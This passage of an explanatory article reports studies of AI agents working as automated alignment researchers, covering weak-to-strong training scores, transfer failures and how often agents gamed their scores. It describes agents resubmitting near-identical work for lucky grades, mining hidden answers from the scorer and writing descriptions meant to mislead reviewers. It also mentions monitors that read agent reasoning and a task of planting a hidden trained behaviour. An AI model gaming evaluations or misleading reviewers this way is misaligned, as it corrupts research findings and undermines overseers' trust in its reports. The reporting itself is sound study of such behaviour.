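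The winner only just passed. Its refusal score was 1.047 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.011 for the untrained model. The rule rejected a model if the lower end of its confidence interval was above 1.024, and the winner's lower end rounded to 1.024. On a 72-billion-parameter model, the winner passed by 0.001. These differences in refusals are tiny. But if refusing more raises the safety score, the highest-scoring model that passes will usually be close to the limit, and some models there pass only because of measurement error that happens to favor them.

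### Weak teachers and strong students

Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already tested automated researchers on a different problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026). The agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

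On a dataset of preferences between chat answers, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The test items were hidden, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, so 0.97 is a proxy score.

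To test the methods on data that the search hadn't used, the researchers applied two of the best to mathematics and programming, allowing changes to settings such as the learning rate but not to the methods themselves. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but worsened results in programming. Wen and colleagues explain that it relies heavily on the strong model's first guesses, which are much less accurate for code. This is another example of mismatch, because the method's high score on chat data depended partly on a condition that didn't hold in programming.

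Wen and colleagues used one of the agents' methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 at production scale, and the best version improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the one named by Wen and colleagues had scored 0.78 on the chat data, not 0.97. They suspect that they drew too little information from the larger model, since they tried only one simple way of asking for its judgments. One failed transfer doesn't show that the other methods would fail too. But the search had improved results for one pair of small models on one kind of data, and its score didn't measure whether the methods would work at a larger scale.

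### How often agents gamed their scores

In the August study, Chen and colleagues had a monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning. It found attempts to cheat in 39 (2.4%). Of these, 26 were the repeat runs mentioned earlier. Most of the others involved training data that imitated a benchmark, or descriptions meant to mislead the reviewer.

At this rate, a search of 160 methods contains about four attempts, so nearly every search will include at least one. The attempts had little effect here. Only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. None became a reported result. The rate counts only attempts the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future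 models might not.

Gaming was harder to contain in the April study. The agents found patterns in the mathematics and programming data that let them score well without learning from the weak teacher, so Wen and colleagues used only the chat data for the search. Agents also kept the luckiest of many runs and extracted information about hidden answers from the scoring system. None of the researchers had predicted this. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught but do not report an overall rate of gaming.

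Case studies that another group published in August 2026 suggest that the type of score affects how agents behave. The group ran teams of four to six Claude agents for about 16 hours at a time, with a leaderboard based on a held-out score. One team had to gather evidence for a given claim and write a blog post, which a language model graded. The agents soon decided that the grades were noisy. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed, and they were resubmitting the same text in the hope of a better grade. A repeat with a different model had a similar result. One agent began to collect new evidence after a restart cleared its context, but it went back to trying to raise its score as soon as it lost first place.

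Another team of agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so that the behaviour would survive further training. The score reached its maximum almost immediately, so the agents designed harder tests and used them to improve their methods. The researchers considered this by far the most successful of the three runs, and the agents behaved similarly when it was repeated. In the remaining run, the score rose steadily, but one agent submitted more than ten near-identical methods in a row because it had decided that the score was mostly noise. This was found only on a closer look, after the researcher in charge had judged all the agents' work valuable.

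Three runs chosen as illustrations can't show how common such behaviour is. In two of them, agents resubmitted nearly the same work to try for a lucky score, which was also the most common kind of cheating that Chen and colleagues found. Rescoring the leading methods on fresh items would remove the effect of this luck.
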